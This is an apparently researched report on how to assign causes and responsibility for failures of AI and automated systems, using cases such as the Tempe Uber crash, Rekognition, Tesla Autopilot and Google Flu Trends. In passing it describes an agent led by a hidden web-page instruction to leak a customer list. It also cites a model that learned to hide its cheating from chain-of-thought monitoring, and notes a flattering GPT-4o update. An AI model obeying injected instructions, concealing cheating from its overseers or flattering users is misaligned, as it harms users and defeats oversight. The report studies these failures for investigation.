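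Courts normally judge a product by the safety people could expect when the manufacturer placed it on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it after that, when it gave up control. Being able to supply software updates counts as control. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, but not if the defect results from software the manufacturer controls, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

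Suppose the company's classifier was safe enough for the clinic's patients in 2027, became unsafe as they aged, and injured one of them in 2030. If the company could have sent an update, the injured patient could argue that the product was defective without it. The patient would have to show that safety required the update, since the directive explicitly rules out inferring a defect merely from the existence of a better version. The company could reply that it never sold the product for use on older people.

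The directive also limits the company's ability to use the clinic's conduct as a defence. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage. So if the product was defective, the company can't reduce what it owes an injured patient by blaming the nurse or the broker, though it may be able to recover some of the money from them under national law.

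Claimants also get easier access to evidence. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. The rule could weaken a company's incentive to withhold logs that show how people actually used its system.

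The directive applies to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither law.

### Intended use at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices for a stated *intended use* and for more specific *indications*, which describe the condition and the patients and can also name equipment. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. The indications specified one camera, the Topcon NW400. A clinic that used the program on the right patients but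 with another camera would have been using it off-label, and Castro and colleagues would call the change of camera an acquisition shift.

Under FDA regulations, a device's intended use is the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The agency can infer this intent from advertising, statements by the company's representatives and the device's design. But since a 2021 amendment, the regulations have specified that a company does not establish a new intended use merely by knowing that doctors use its device for something else. Doctors may generally use a legally marketed device off-label for their own patients. The American rule therefore protects the clinic company more than the idea of foreseeable misuse does, at least on the question of what the product is for. A patient could still sue under state product liability law.

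Software that changes after release is harder to fit into such a system. Developers of AI-enabled devices can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future modifications and how the developer will test them. The developer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA advises developers to keep planned changes within the device's intended use. The clinic company could plan to retrain its classifier every year on new data from adults under sixty. It would normally need to make a new submission to the FDA to extend the classifier's use to patients over sixty.

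### Faults, limits and attacks in road vehicles

Car engineers divide the same ground among three international standards. Suppose that a car with automatic emergency braking fails to brake for a pedestrian:

| Standard | Source of danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (functional safety) | A fault in the electrical or electronic systems | A loose connector cuts off the camera |
| ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) | A system without a fault that is not good enough for the situation, or foreseeable misuse | The camera software can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun |
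| ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) | An attack | An intruder sends false messages over the car's internal network |

ISO 21448 exists because a car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. It covers both unrepresentative data and distribution shift. If the software misses people on electric scooters, engineers have to treat the failure as a performance limit, whether scooters appeared after training or the developer forgot to include them in the training data. A pipeline fault, such as a camera feed with the wrong scale, would more likely belong under ISO 26262.

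The standard also distinguishes two kinds of foreseeable misuse. *Direct* misuse can itself trigger dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a town. *Indirect* misuse makes it harder for the driver to prevent an accident, as when he stops watching the road. The standard excludes abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand might count as abuse the first time a driver does it. Once such weights are on sale and widely known, the practice is still deliberate but hard to call unforeseeable.

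### Rekognition: which task, and which threshold

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives a score for how similar the faces are. The operator sets a threshold, and pairs that score above it count as matches. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but also fewer true ones.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition software, Rekognition, by comparing portraits of the 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. It used the default confidence threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

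Amazon objected that a threshold of 80% was acceptable for pictures of everyday objects but too low for identifying people. It said it advised the police to use at least 95%, a figure it later raised to 99%. Amazon then reported that its own test, which used a larger collection of faces and a 99% threshold, misidentified no members of Congress.

A threshold that seems strict for comparing two photographs can be far too loose for searching a large database. The ACLU's test involved about 13.4 million comparisons (535 members × 25,000 photographs). If each of the 28 misidentified members matched one photograph, the software made only about one false match per 480,000 comparisons, yet it misidentified 5% of the members.

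In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested a different Rekognition function, which guesses the gender of a face. It misgendered 31% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that this was *facial analysis*, which assigns a face to a category, and that the police would use *facial recognition*, which compares faces. It also said that the researchers had not tested the latest version.

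Amazon was right that an error rate for gender classification doesn't give the error rate for face matching. But the audit tested a function that Amazon sold, and it found a large gap. Later evidence also suggested the concern about matching was reasonable. In 2019 the standards institute NIST published a test of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. For many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common among some groups, including people of African and East Asian descent, than among the groups with the lowest rates. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, so the test doesn't show how large the gap was in its product.

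The objection to the threshold is weaker, because the ACLU had used Amazon's default setting, and a developer should expect many customers to leave a default alone. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which Amazon had presented as a model customer, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set a threshold. Its officers received the five most similar faces for each search, however poor the matches were, so advice about a 99% threshold would not have protected anyone. In 2020 Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely.

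### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters for a theft he had not committed, and held him for about thirty hours. A security camera had recorded a man stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the recording through face recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams as a possible match.

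People offered at least three explanations. Some blamed the image, which was very different from the licence photographs in the database because the still was dim and grainy and the thief wore a cap and did not face the camera. Others pointed to demographic error rates; NIST's 2019 test had included algorithms from the two companies whose technology Michigan used. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, blamed poor investigative work.

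The first two explanations concern the software, and either could have contributed. A higher rate of false matches among Black people makes such an error more likely, but we can't conclude from it that this match would have been correct if Williams had been white. Investigators could have tested how much the image mattered by repeating the search with clearer photographs of people with similar features.

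The intended-use view gives the most weight to police practice. The state police report warned in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives took one further step. They showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording. She picked Williams, but because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the man in the recording, her choice was not independent evidence that he was that man.

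The police had therefore used a lead as if it were an identification. But this was also foreseeable, because a detective with a name, a photograph and little other evidence is likely to rely on them too much, whatever the warning. When the city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it paid him $300,000 and agreed to rules that go further than a warning. The settlement did not change the software, but Detroit police may no longer arrest people on the basis of face recognition results alone, or put a suspect in a photo line-up without independent evidence that connects the person with the crime.

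### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at the end of the road at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

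Tesla blamed McGee. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's automatic speed control, and Tesla had instructed drivers to stay attentive. The company argued that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Chatbot makers have used a similar misuse defence in lawsuits over their products.

The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was at fault but argued that Tesla was too. Tesla had designed the steering function mainly for controlled-access motorways and stated this in the manual, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" and public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged drivers to trust it too much. After a fatal crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that manufacturers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions for which they had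 designed them.

In ISO 21448's terms, switching on the system on an unsuitable road was direct misuse, and reaching for the phone was indirect misuse. A restriction based on the car's location would have addressed the direct misuse. It might not have prevented the crash, because McGee could have reached for his phone anyway. The plaintiffs argued that he reached for it because he trusted the car to stop.

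On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, and the case would go to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, so the allocation of fault may not be final.

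The percentages also reflect Florida law. Under the new EU directive, if a court had found the car defective, McGee's driving could not have reduced Tesla's liability to Benavides's family, because he was a third party. Tesla would have owed them full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from him. The same finding of driver misuse can therefore cost a manufacturer very different amounts depending on the jurisdiction.

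### When the specification is too narrow

Developers write their own specifications, so they can use them to shift blame to others. The clinic company could restrict its product to adults under forty who have no chronic illness and whose blood pressure a specialist nurse has measured twice. Hardly any of the clinic's patients would qualify, so the company could keep selling the product to ordinary clinics while nearly every failure counted as off-label use. The product's reported accuracy might even improve, because the specification would exclude the difficult patients.

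The AI Act gives providers some encouragement to define a system's purpose narrowly. A narrower purpose reduces the range of people the training data must represent, and a clear ban on high-risk use frees the original provider from its duty to help any new provider. The purpose can also be hard to establish. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that this is particularly difficult with general-purpose and agentic systems.

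Defenders of the intended-use view reply that the test also covers uses the company could foresee, not just those it specified. If a company sells a product to clinics where most patients are over forty, it can foresee that staff will use it on them even if its label excludes them. Its sales records, support requests and usage logs may prove that it knew. The company then has to do more than print a restriction. It could block the excluded ages, test the product on the patients it will actually be used on, or stop selling to clinics that cannot comply.

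The AI Act's new rule on sexual images follows this reasoning. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies even if the system's stated purpose does not include such images, as long as they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report.

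Foreseeability is harder to judge than compliance with a written age limit. After an accident, almost any mistake can seem predictable, and a developer that had to prevent every imaginable misuse might release nothing. Evidence from before the accident is therefore the most useful. If ten clinics had asked the company how to enter patients over sixty, it should have expected another clinic to enter them. If nobody had asked and the screen rejected ages above sixty, a nurse who typed in a false age would bear much more of the responsibility.

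## The investigators' view: failures have several contributing factors

A single missed illness at the clinic could have three causes at once: the clinic's patients are getting older, the training set had few older patients, and a nurse typed in a false age. Accident investigators list every contributing factor instead of choosing one, and ask who could have changed each. On this view, any of the four diagnoses may be among the factors, and there are usually others too.

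Aviation investigators look for several contributing factors in an accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a scheme from that field that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts (such as a pilot's error), the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. One accident can have causes at every level.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

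On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point without a crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline from the car's own data:

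| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software classed her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
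| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so after each change it had no record that Herzberg had been walking across the road.

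The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, and the NTSB gives two different reasons. In its account of the recorded data, the NTSB attributes the failure to the missing crosswalk and a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. In its later analysis, it treats classification as a separate problem that is difficult for any automated vehicle. The first reason points to a design decision. If classification was a separate problem, a gap in the training data, such as too few examples of people pushing bicycles, could have contributed, but an investigator would have to examine the data to find out.

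The braking rules made the outcome worse. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, because it was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It had also limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and the software would not brake hard just to soften a collision it could not avoid. When it recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and, judging by the recorded speeds, was about 22.2 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at the limit would have reduced the speed at impact to

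√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.2) ≈ 7.9 metres per second

or about 18 mph instead of 39. However, Uber had also limited how abruptly the braking could increase. With that limit in force, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little.

### Several changes that could have prevented the death

In Tempe, several conditions pass the test for a contributing factor.

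The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research centre tested the standard car with a dummy on a closed course, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

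Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for jaywalkers. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the new version would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle tests.

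Uber could have expected the operator to become complacent. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Earlier on the same trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. If she had done this on previous trips, a supervisor who checked the recordings could have stopped her from driving. According to Fortune, Uber's test unit also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

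The test does not explain why the NTSB called the operator's inattention the probable cause and the other conditions only contributing factors. Perhaps the NTSB ranked her inattention first because she was the last safeguard. The ranking had little influence on the remedies, since all six recommendations went to organisations: Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle authorities.

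The four diagnoses cover only part of this crash. Nobody attacked the car. Uber was using the software as it intended, on a designated route, within its speed limit for tests and at night, when it allowed testing. The operator's phone use was foreseeable indirect misuse. A recent change in the world probably doesn't explain the crash, because the test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. Gaps in the training data remain possible. But the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system and the unwatched recordings fit none of the four diagnoses.

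### Inferring causes from news reports

Most AI failures leave the public with far less evidence. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, point out that AI had no equivalent of aviation's mandatory incident reports and that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of a failure. They propose a way to infer causes from the press reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group. Their scheme is called *Goals, Methods and Failures* (GMF), and an annotator works through it in steps:

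1. Tag the system's goal, which the reports nearly always make clear.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and the technologies involved in them.
3. Use these and general technical knowledge to tag the likely technology.
4. Look up incidents with the same technology, and tag the likely technical causes, such as "Concept Drift" or "Distributional Bias".

The annotator links each tag to a passage in the reports and marks it "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only probable. In one example, from 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal, translation, is obvious from the news, but the annotator has to rely on other translation failures and on experts to infer the technology and the reason for the error.

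In the 2022 pilot, annotators tagged 41 incidents with an average of 3.78 technical causes each. This supports the investigators' view that failures rarely have a single cause, although annotators will tend to apply several tags if the scheme encourages it. About 51% of all tags were only "potential". The share among causes was probably higher, because the 51% includes goals, which were probably "known" more often. Incidents had on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 causes, so if all the goals were "known", about 61% of the technologies and causes were only "potential".

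Using earlier incidents also risks circularity. If annotators have often blamed unrepresentative data for face recognition errors, the next annotator with a vague report about face recognition will see that cause suggested and may apply the same tag, which raises the count without new evidence.

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page listed "Generalization Failure" as a known cause in 68 incidents and a potential one in 24. "Distributional Bias" was known in 39 and potential in 25. Annotators were therefore less certain about bias, perhaps because they would need the training data to confirm it. "Concept Drift" was not among the five most common known causes, so annotators had marked it as known in at most 36 incidents.

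We can't tell from these counts how often failures result from distribution shift, because "generalization failure" means only that a model did badly on new cases. That happens both when the world changes and when the developer collected the wrong data. An annotator could give the clinic's classifier this tag without knowing whether the engineer or the manager was right.

### CSET's six mechanisms

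Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses the same database but asks how each harm came about. She works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and distinguishes six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Meaning | Closest of the four diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm | None |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Hostile use |
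| Attack | A cyberattack makes the system behave harmfully | Hostile use |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | Distribution shift or biased data |
| Failure of human oversight | The people supervising the system do not catch or correct a problem | None |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm as a side effect of the setting | Scope creep, in part |

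Hoffmann coded a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. AI failure includes both degraded performance and biased output, so the count does not separate distribution shift from flawed data. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, because outsiders did not know which model was involved.

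Scope creep has no clear place in this scheme. Hoffmann's "misuse" covers only malicious use, which excludes the nurse. One example of "integration harm" is software that Starbucks used for its designed purpose, matching employees' shifts to expected customer numbers, which gave employees irregular hours at short notice. If the clinic's classifier misses an illness in a patient of 74, a coder might choose integration harm because the setting was wrong or AI failure because the output was wrong. Hoffmann's definition of integration harm requires a system that functions as intended, which favours AI failure.

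The separate category for human oversight is useful because the four diagnoses leave it out. Hoffmann describes voice recognition software that a testing company used to catch cheating in English tests for British visas. It flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree to invalidate a result, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Better software would have helped, and so would a reviewer who questioned such a high rate of suspected cheating.

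The choice of mechanism can also determine who appears to be at fault. Hoffmann codes at least eleven wrongful arrests that followed face recognition searches as AI failure. In Robert Williams's case, police practice was at least as important as the false match, so another coder could reasonably have recorded a failure of human oversight as well, which Hoffmann's scheme allows.

### The MIT taxonomy and automated coding

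Researchers at MIT maintain the AI Risk Repository, which according to Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, brings together more than 1,600 descriptions of risks. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by three variables:

- *Entity*: whether an AI system or a human causes the harm.
- *Intent*: whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal or an unexpected one.
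- *Timing*: whether the harm occurs before or after deployment.

Each variable also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The taxonomy separates deliberate attacks from accidents, but it does little to separate the remaining diagnoses. If one classifier misses an illness because the patients have changed, and another misses it because the developer sampled the wrong patients, both failures would be coded as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment". The timing variable doesn't distinguish them because it records when the harm occurs, not when the mismatch arose. In the Tempe case, a coder would also have to choose between the software and the operator as the entity, or pick "other".

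MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a large language model to apply this taxonomy to reports from the AI Incident Database. A model can classify thousands of reports quickly, but if a report doesn't mention the training data, any label about that data is a guess, even if it's stated confidently.

Popchanovska and colleagues also automated their coding but recorded responses instead of causes. They extracted the actions that companies and authorities took from 6,893 news articles and assigned 23,994 labels, or about 3.5 per article. Responses are easier to find in the news than causes, but they are weak evidence of what caused a failure. For example, Microsoft took Tay offline, which made sense whether hostile users or the design was mainly to blame.

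### Would another coder agree?

The figures from these databases are more useful if different coders reach the same answers. Hoffmann presents the coding as her own analysis and reports no comparison with a second coder. Pittaras and McGregor mention agreement between annotators only as a possible requirement for later versions of their data.

A simple percentage of agreement would not be enough, because coders also agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

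κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose two coders each label 45% of incidents as AI failures, close to Hoffmann's share. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of incidents. If they actually agreed on 75%, kappa would be only about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Even a high kappa shows only that coders read the reports in the same way. If every news article about an incident repeats the company's claim of a coordinated attack, two people and a language model may all record an attack and all be wrong. A better check would be to give coders only the early news reports on incidents that were later fully investigated, such as the Tempe crash, and compare their answers with the investigators' findings.

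### Medical devices: bad inputs and missing categories

Manufacturers and hospitals in the United States report problems with medical devices to the FDA, and these reports are usually more direct accounts than news articles. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 such reports about devices that use machine learning. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. Many of these would count as pipeline faults or acquisition shifts, for example when a scanner produces an image that the algorithm can't process properly.

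Problems with how people used the devices accounted for only 7% of the events, but they were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the devices themselves. Counting causes can therefore give a misleading idea of where the danger lies. However, people may be more likely to report a mistake in use if it hurt someone, which could exaggerate the difference.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on roughly 950 devices and found the reporting system poorly suited to AI. The system's categories come from ordinary medical equipment, and it has no proper way to record concept drift or covariate shift.

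Adding a box for drift to the form would only partly solve this, because each report describes one event and drift is a change across many cases. When the clinic's error rate rises from 90 to 190 per thousand patients, the new errors look just like the old ones, so a doctor who reports a missed illness can't tell whether it belongs to the original 90 or the additional 100. To detect drift, somebody has to count errors over time and know how many patients of each kind the clinic examined.

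### Records that would separate the diagnoses

The operator in Tempe told investigators that just before the crash her attention was on the tablet that Uber's operators used to log unusual events. If that had been true, Uber's decision to have one person both watch the road and log events would have explained the crash better. But the tablet's data showed no interaction before the crash, and a streaming service's records showed that a video was playing. Investigators needed these records because studying the driving software could not have settled whether she was using the tablet.

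AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and email accounts. For investigating incidents with agents, Ezell and colleagues recommend activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. The logs include users' instructions and the agent's *chain of thought*, the intermediate text in which it works out what to do. Public databases usually lack such material because it can be sensitive and companies report voluntarily.

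These categories, together with the evidence from the earlier disputes, suggest what an investigator should ask for:

| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Did the cases change after release? | Dated inputs and outcomes from use, and the same figures for the period when the developer collected the training data |
| Were the training data flawed? | Sources of the data, instructions for labelling, independent labels for a sample |
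| Did somebody attack the system? | Complete inputs, account and access logs, the order of attempts, text that the system received from websites and other tools |
| Did people use it outside its purpose? | Instructions and sales material from the time, usage logs, support requests |
| Was there a pipeline fault? | Raw inputs before processing, version histories of software, sensors and tools |
| Did supervision fail? | Alerts, the time people had to respond, their decisions, reviews of earlier cases |

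Suppose an office agent emails a customer list to a stranger. The log of everything the agent read might contain a web page with a hidden instruction to send the list, which would be strong evidence of an attack. If there is no such instruction, the user's request may have been ambiguous, or the developer's standing instructions may have encouraged the agent to share files. The tool records would show whether the agent needed access to the customer list. Even if there was an attack, Ezell and colleagues would list weak input filtering as a factor, because the developer could have blocked the attack.

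Complete records don't always make the cause clear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had full access to the system, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. A model's chain of thought can also mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which a model penalised during training for writing about cheating learned to hide its cheating.

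Companies have to decide which records to keep before they know what a dispute will be about. If the clinic deletes patients' ages after a month to protect their privacy, nobody will be able to tell later when the mix of patients changed. It could instead keep monthly totals by age group, which would show the change without identifying anyone.

### Does a long list let everyone escape responsibility?

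The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. People may speak more openly to investigators who aren't trying to establish liability. But a long list of factors can also make it easier for each party to blame another. Uber could blame the operator, she could blame Uber for leaving her alone with a monotonous task, and both could blame Arizona.

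The legal outcome of the crash gives this objection some support. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The organisational failures that the NTSB described at length led to no criminal conviction.

However, a single diagnosis would not necessarily have been fairer. If investigators had considered only the operator's phone use, the public might never have learned about the unwatched recordings or the disabled Volvo system. Courts can also divide responsibility among several parties, as the jury did in the case against Tesla, but to do so they need to know what each party did.

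A good list of contributing factors also leaves out those the evidence doesn't support. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, the operator's driving experience and mechanical defects. One nearby street light was not working, but investigators found the road was bright enough to see Herzberg. A company that claims that many factors contributed to a failure should be able to show the same kind of evidence for each.

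Causing an accident is also different from being at fault for it. Herzberg's decision to cross there contributed to her death and broke Arizona law, but Uber knew that people crossed roads this way and was responsible for testing a car that could cope with them. To decide fault, courts and regulators also ask, for example, whether a party could have foreseen the danger and had a duty to prevent it. An investigator can help by recording who controlled each factor, what that party knew at the time and what a change would have cost.

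## Disagreement over timing: did the world change, or was the system unfit at release?

Uber's software failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path because of a design weakness that existed before the car set off. In many other failures, the parties disagree about when the problem began. Blaming "distribution shift" implies that the system was sound until something changed, while blaming "biased data" implies that it was unsound from the start. The broad statistical definition of shift covers both cases, but a developer who blames shift in a dispute over money usually means that the world changed after the sale.

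### The release-day test

Investigators can separate the two claims by asking whether the model would have failed on the day of release if tested on a fair sample of its intended cases. The model here is the version that later failed, with no retraining, and a fair sample is a random one whose correct answers don't depend on the model.

At the clinic, the answer depends on the share of older patients when the classifier arrived. If it was already 70%, accuracy would have been 81% from the start, and the manager is right. If it was 20%, accuracy would have been 91%, and the engineer is right. If it was 50%, accuracy would have been 85%, so six of the ten points were already lost at the start and four were lost later. A sample of 200 patients would be enough to distinguish the first two cases. The classifier should classify about 182 of them correctly if the engineer is right and about 162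 if the manager is, and either number would typically vary by only four to six by chance.

The test shows when the mismatch began, but not who is responsible for it. If the retirement complex already had planning permission when the company sold the classifier, both sides could have expected older patients, and a good result on the first day would be a weak defence.

Often nobody kept a sample of cases from the time of release. The clinic may still have its appointment books, which give patients' ages, but it would also need reliable diagnoses from that time. The developer may also never have specified which patients the system was meant for. If the company sold its classifier to "clinics", older patients might make up 20% of a fair sample from all clinics but 70% of the patients at this one. The model would then pass a test on the wider sample but fail at this clinic.

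Some products also have no single release day, because the developer updates them every few months. And a sample from one day can't include events that happen once in ten years, even if the developer promised the system would handle them.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. Google designed it to predict the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, a figure that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes about two weeks late. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was predicting more than double the CDC's figure.

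*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) gives reasons for the errors of Google Flu Trends, one of which predates the launch. Google had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched just 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some will match by accident. If only one irrelevant term in a million happened to follow the flu curve, there would be 50 of them, more than the 45 terms that Google used. The developers removed terms about high school basketball, a winter sport, by hand, but less obvious coincidences may have stayed in. Statisticians call it *overfitting* when a model learns accidents of its training data that won't recur.

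In 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, spread outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it completely. Lazer and colleagues concluded that the original version was partly detecting winter rather than flu. It might still have passed a test at release, because detecting winter gives roughly the right answer in an ordinary flu season. The pandemic was a change in the world, but the system was also unfit at release, because a flu monitor needs to detect flu outside the usual season.

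Google revised the model in 2009, and the revised version made the errors of 2013. From late August 2011, it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Many people blamed alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, which could have made healthy people search for symptoms. Lazer and colleagues thought the coverage might have contributed but that it couldn't explain two years of errors, especially since the model had worked during earlier flu scares.

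They considered Google's changes to its search engine more likely. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who typed a general search about flu might see a suggestion about treatments. In February 2012 it reported showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both features could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. This is concept drift, because the same number of searches now corresponds to less illness.

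The evidence for this is circumstantial. Google never published its 45 terms, so Lazer and colleagues used a public Google tool to look for searches whose volume followed the model's errors. They found searches for flu treatments and for the difference between flu and a cold, which the new features would encourage. They also considered whether people had deliberately manipulated the data, as political campaigns do to make a candidate trend on Twitter, but saw no sign of it.

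The dates therefore suggest that a change after release caused the later errors. That does little to excuse Google, because Google made the change. It could also have corrected the model regularly against the CDC's figures. From 2011 to 2013, a simple forecast from older CDC data had an average error 36% smaller than Flu Trends did, and a combination of the two had an average error 52% smaller.

### Zillow Offers

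In 2018, the American property website company Zillow began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them through a service called Zillow Offers. To set an offer, Zillow had to forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. In November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the book value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast a further $240 million to $265 million in losses.

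On a call with investors the same day, Zillow (2021) blamed its price forecasts. The company had aimed to come within 2% of breaking even on the average home. In the second quarter it made 5.76%, and for the fourth it expected to lose between 5% and 7%. The chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said that prices had risen faster than forecast in the first half of the year and that the rise had then slowed sharply.

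Prices didn't have to fall for this to be expensive. Suppose Zillow paid $400,000 for a home in July and planned to sell it in December. If the model expected prices to keep rising by 1.5% a month, it would forecast a sale at about $431,000. If they rose by only 0.5% a month, the home would sell for about $410,000. The difference is 5% of the sale price, more than twice the margin that Zillow allowed itself. (The example leaves out renovation and selling costs.)

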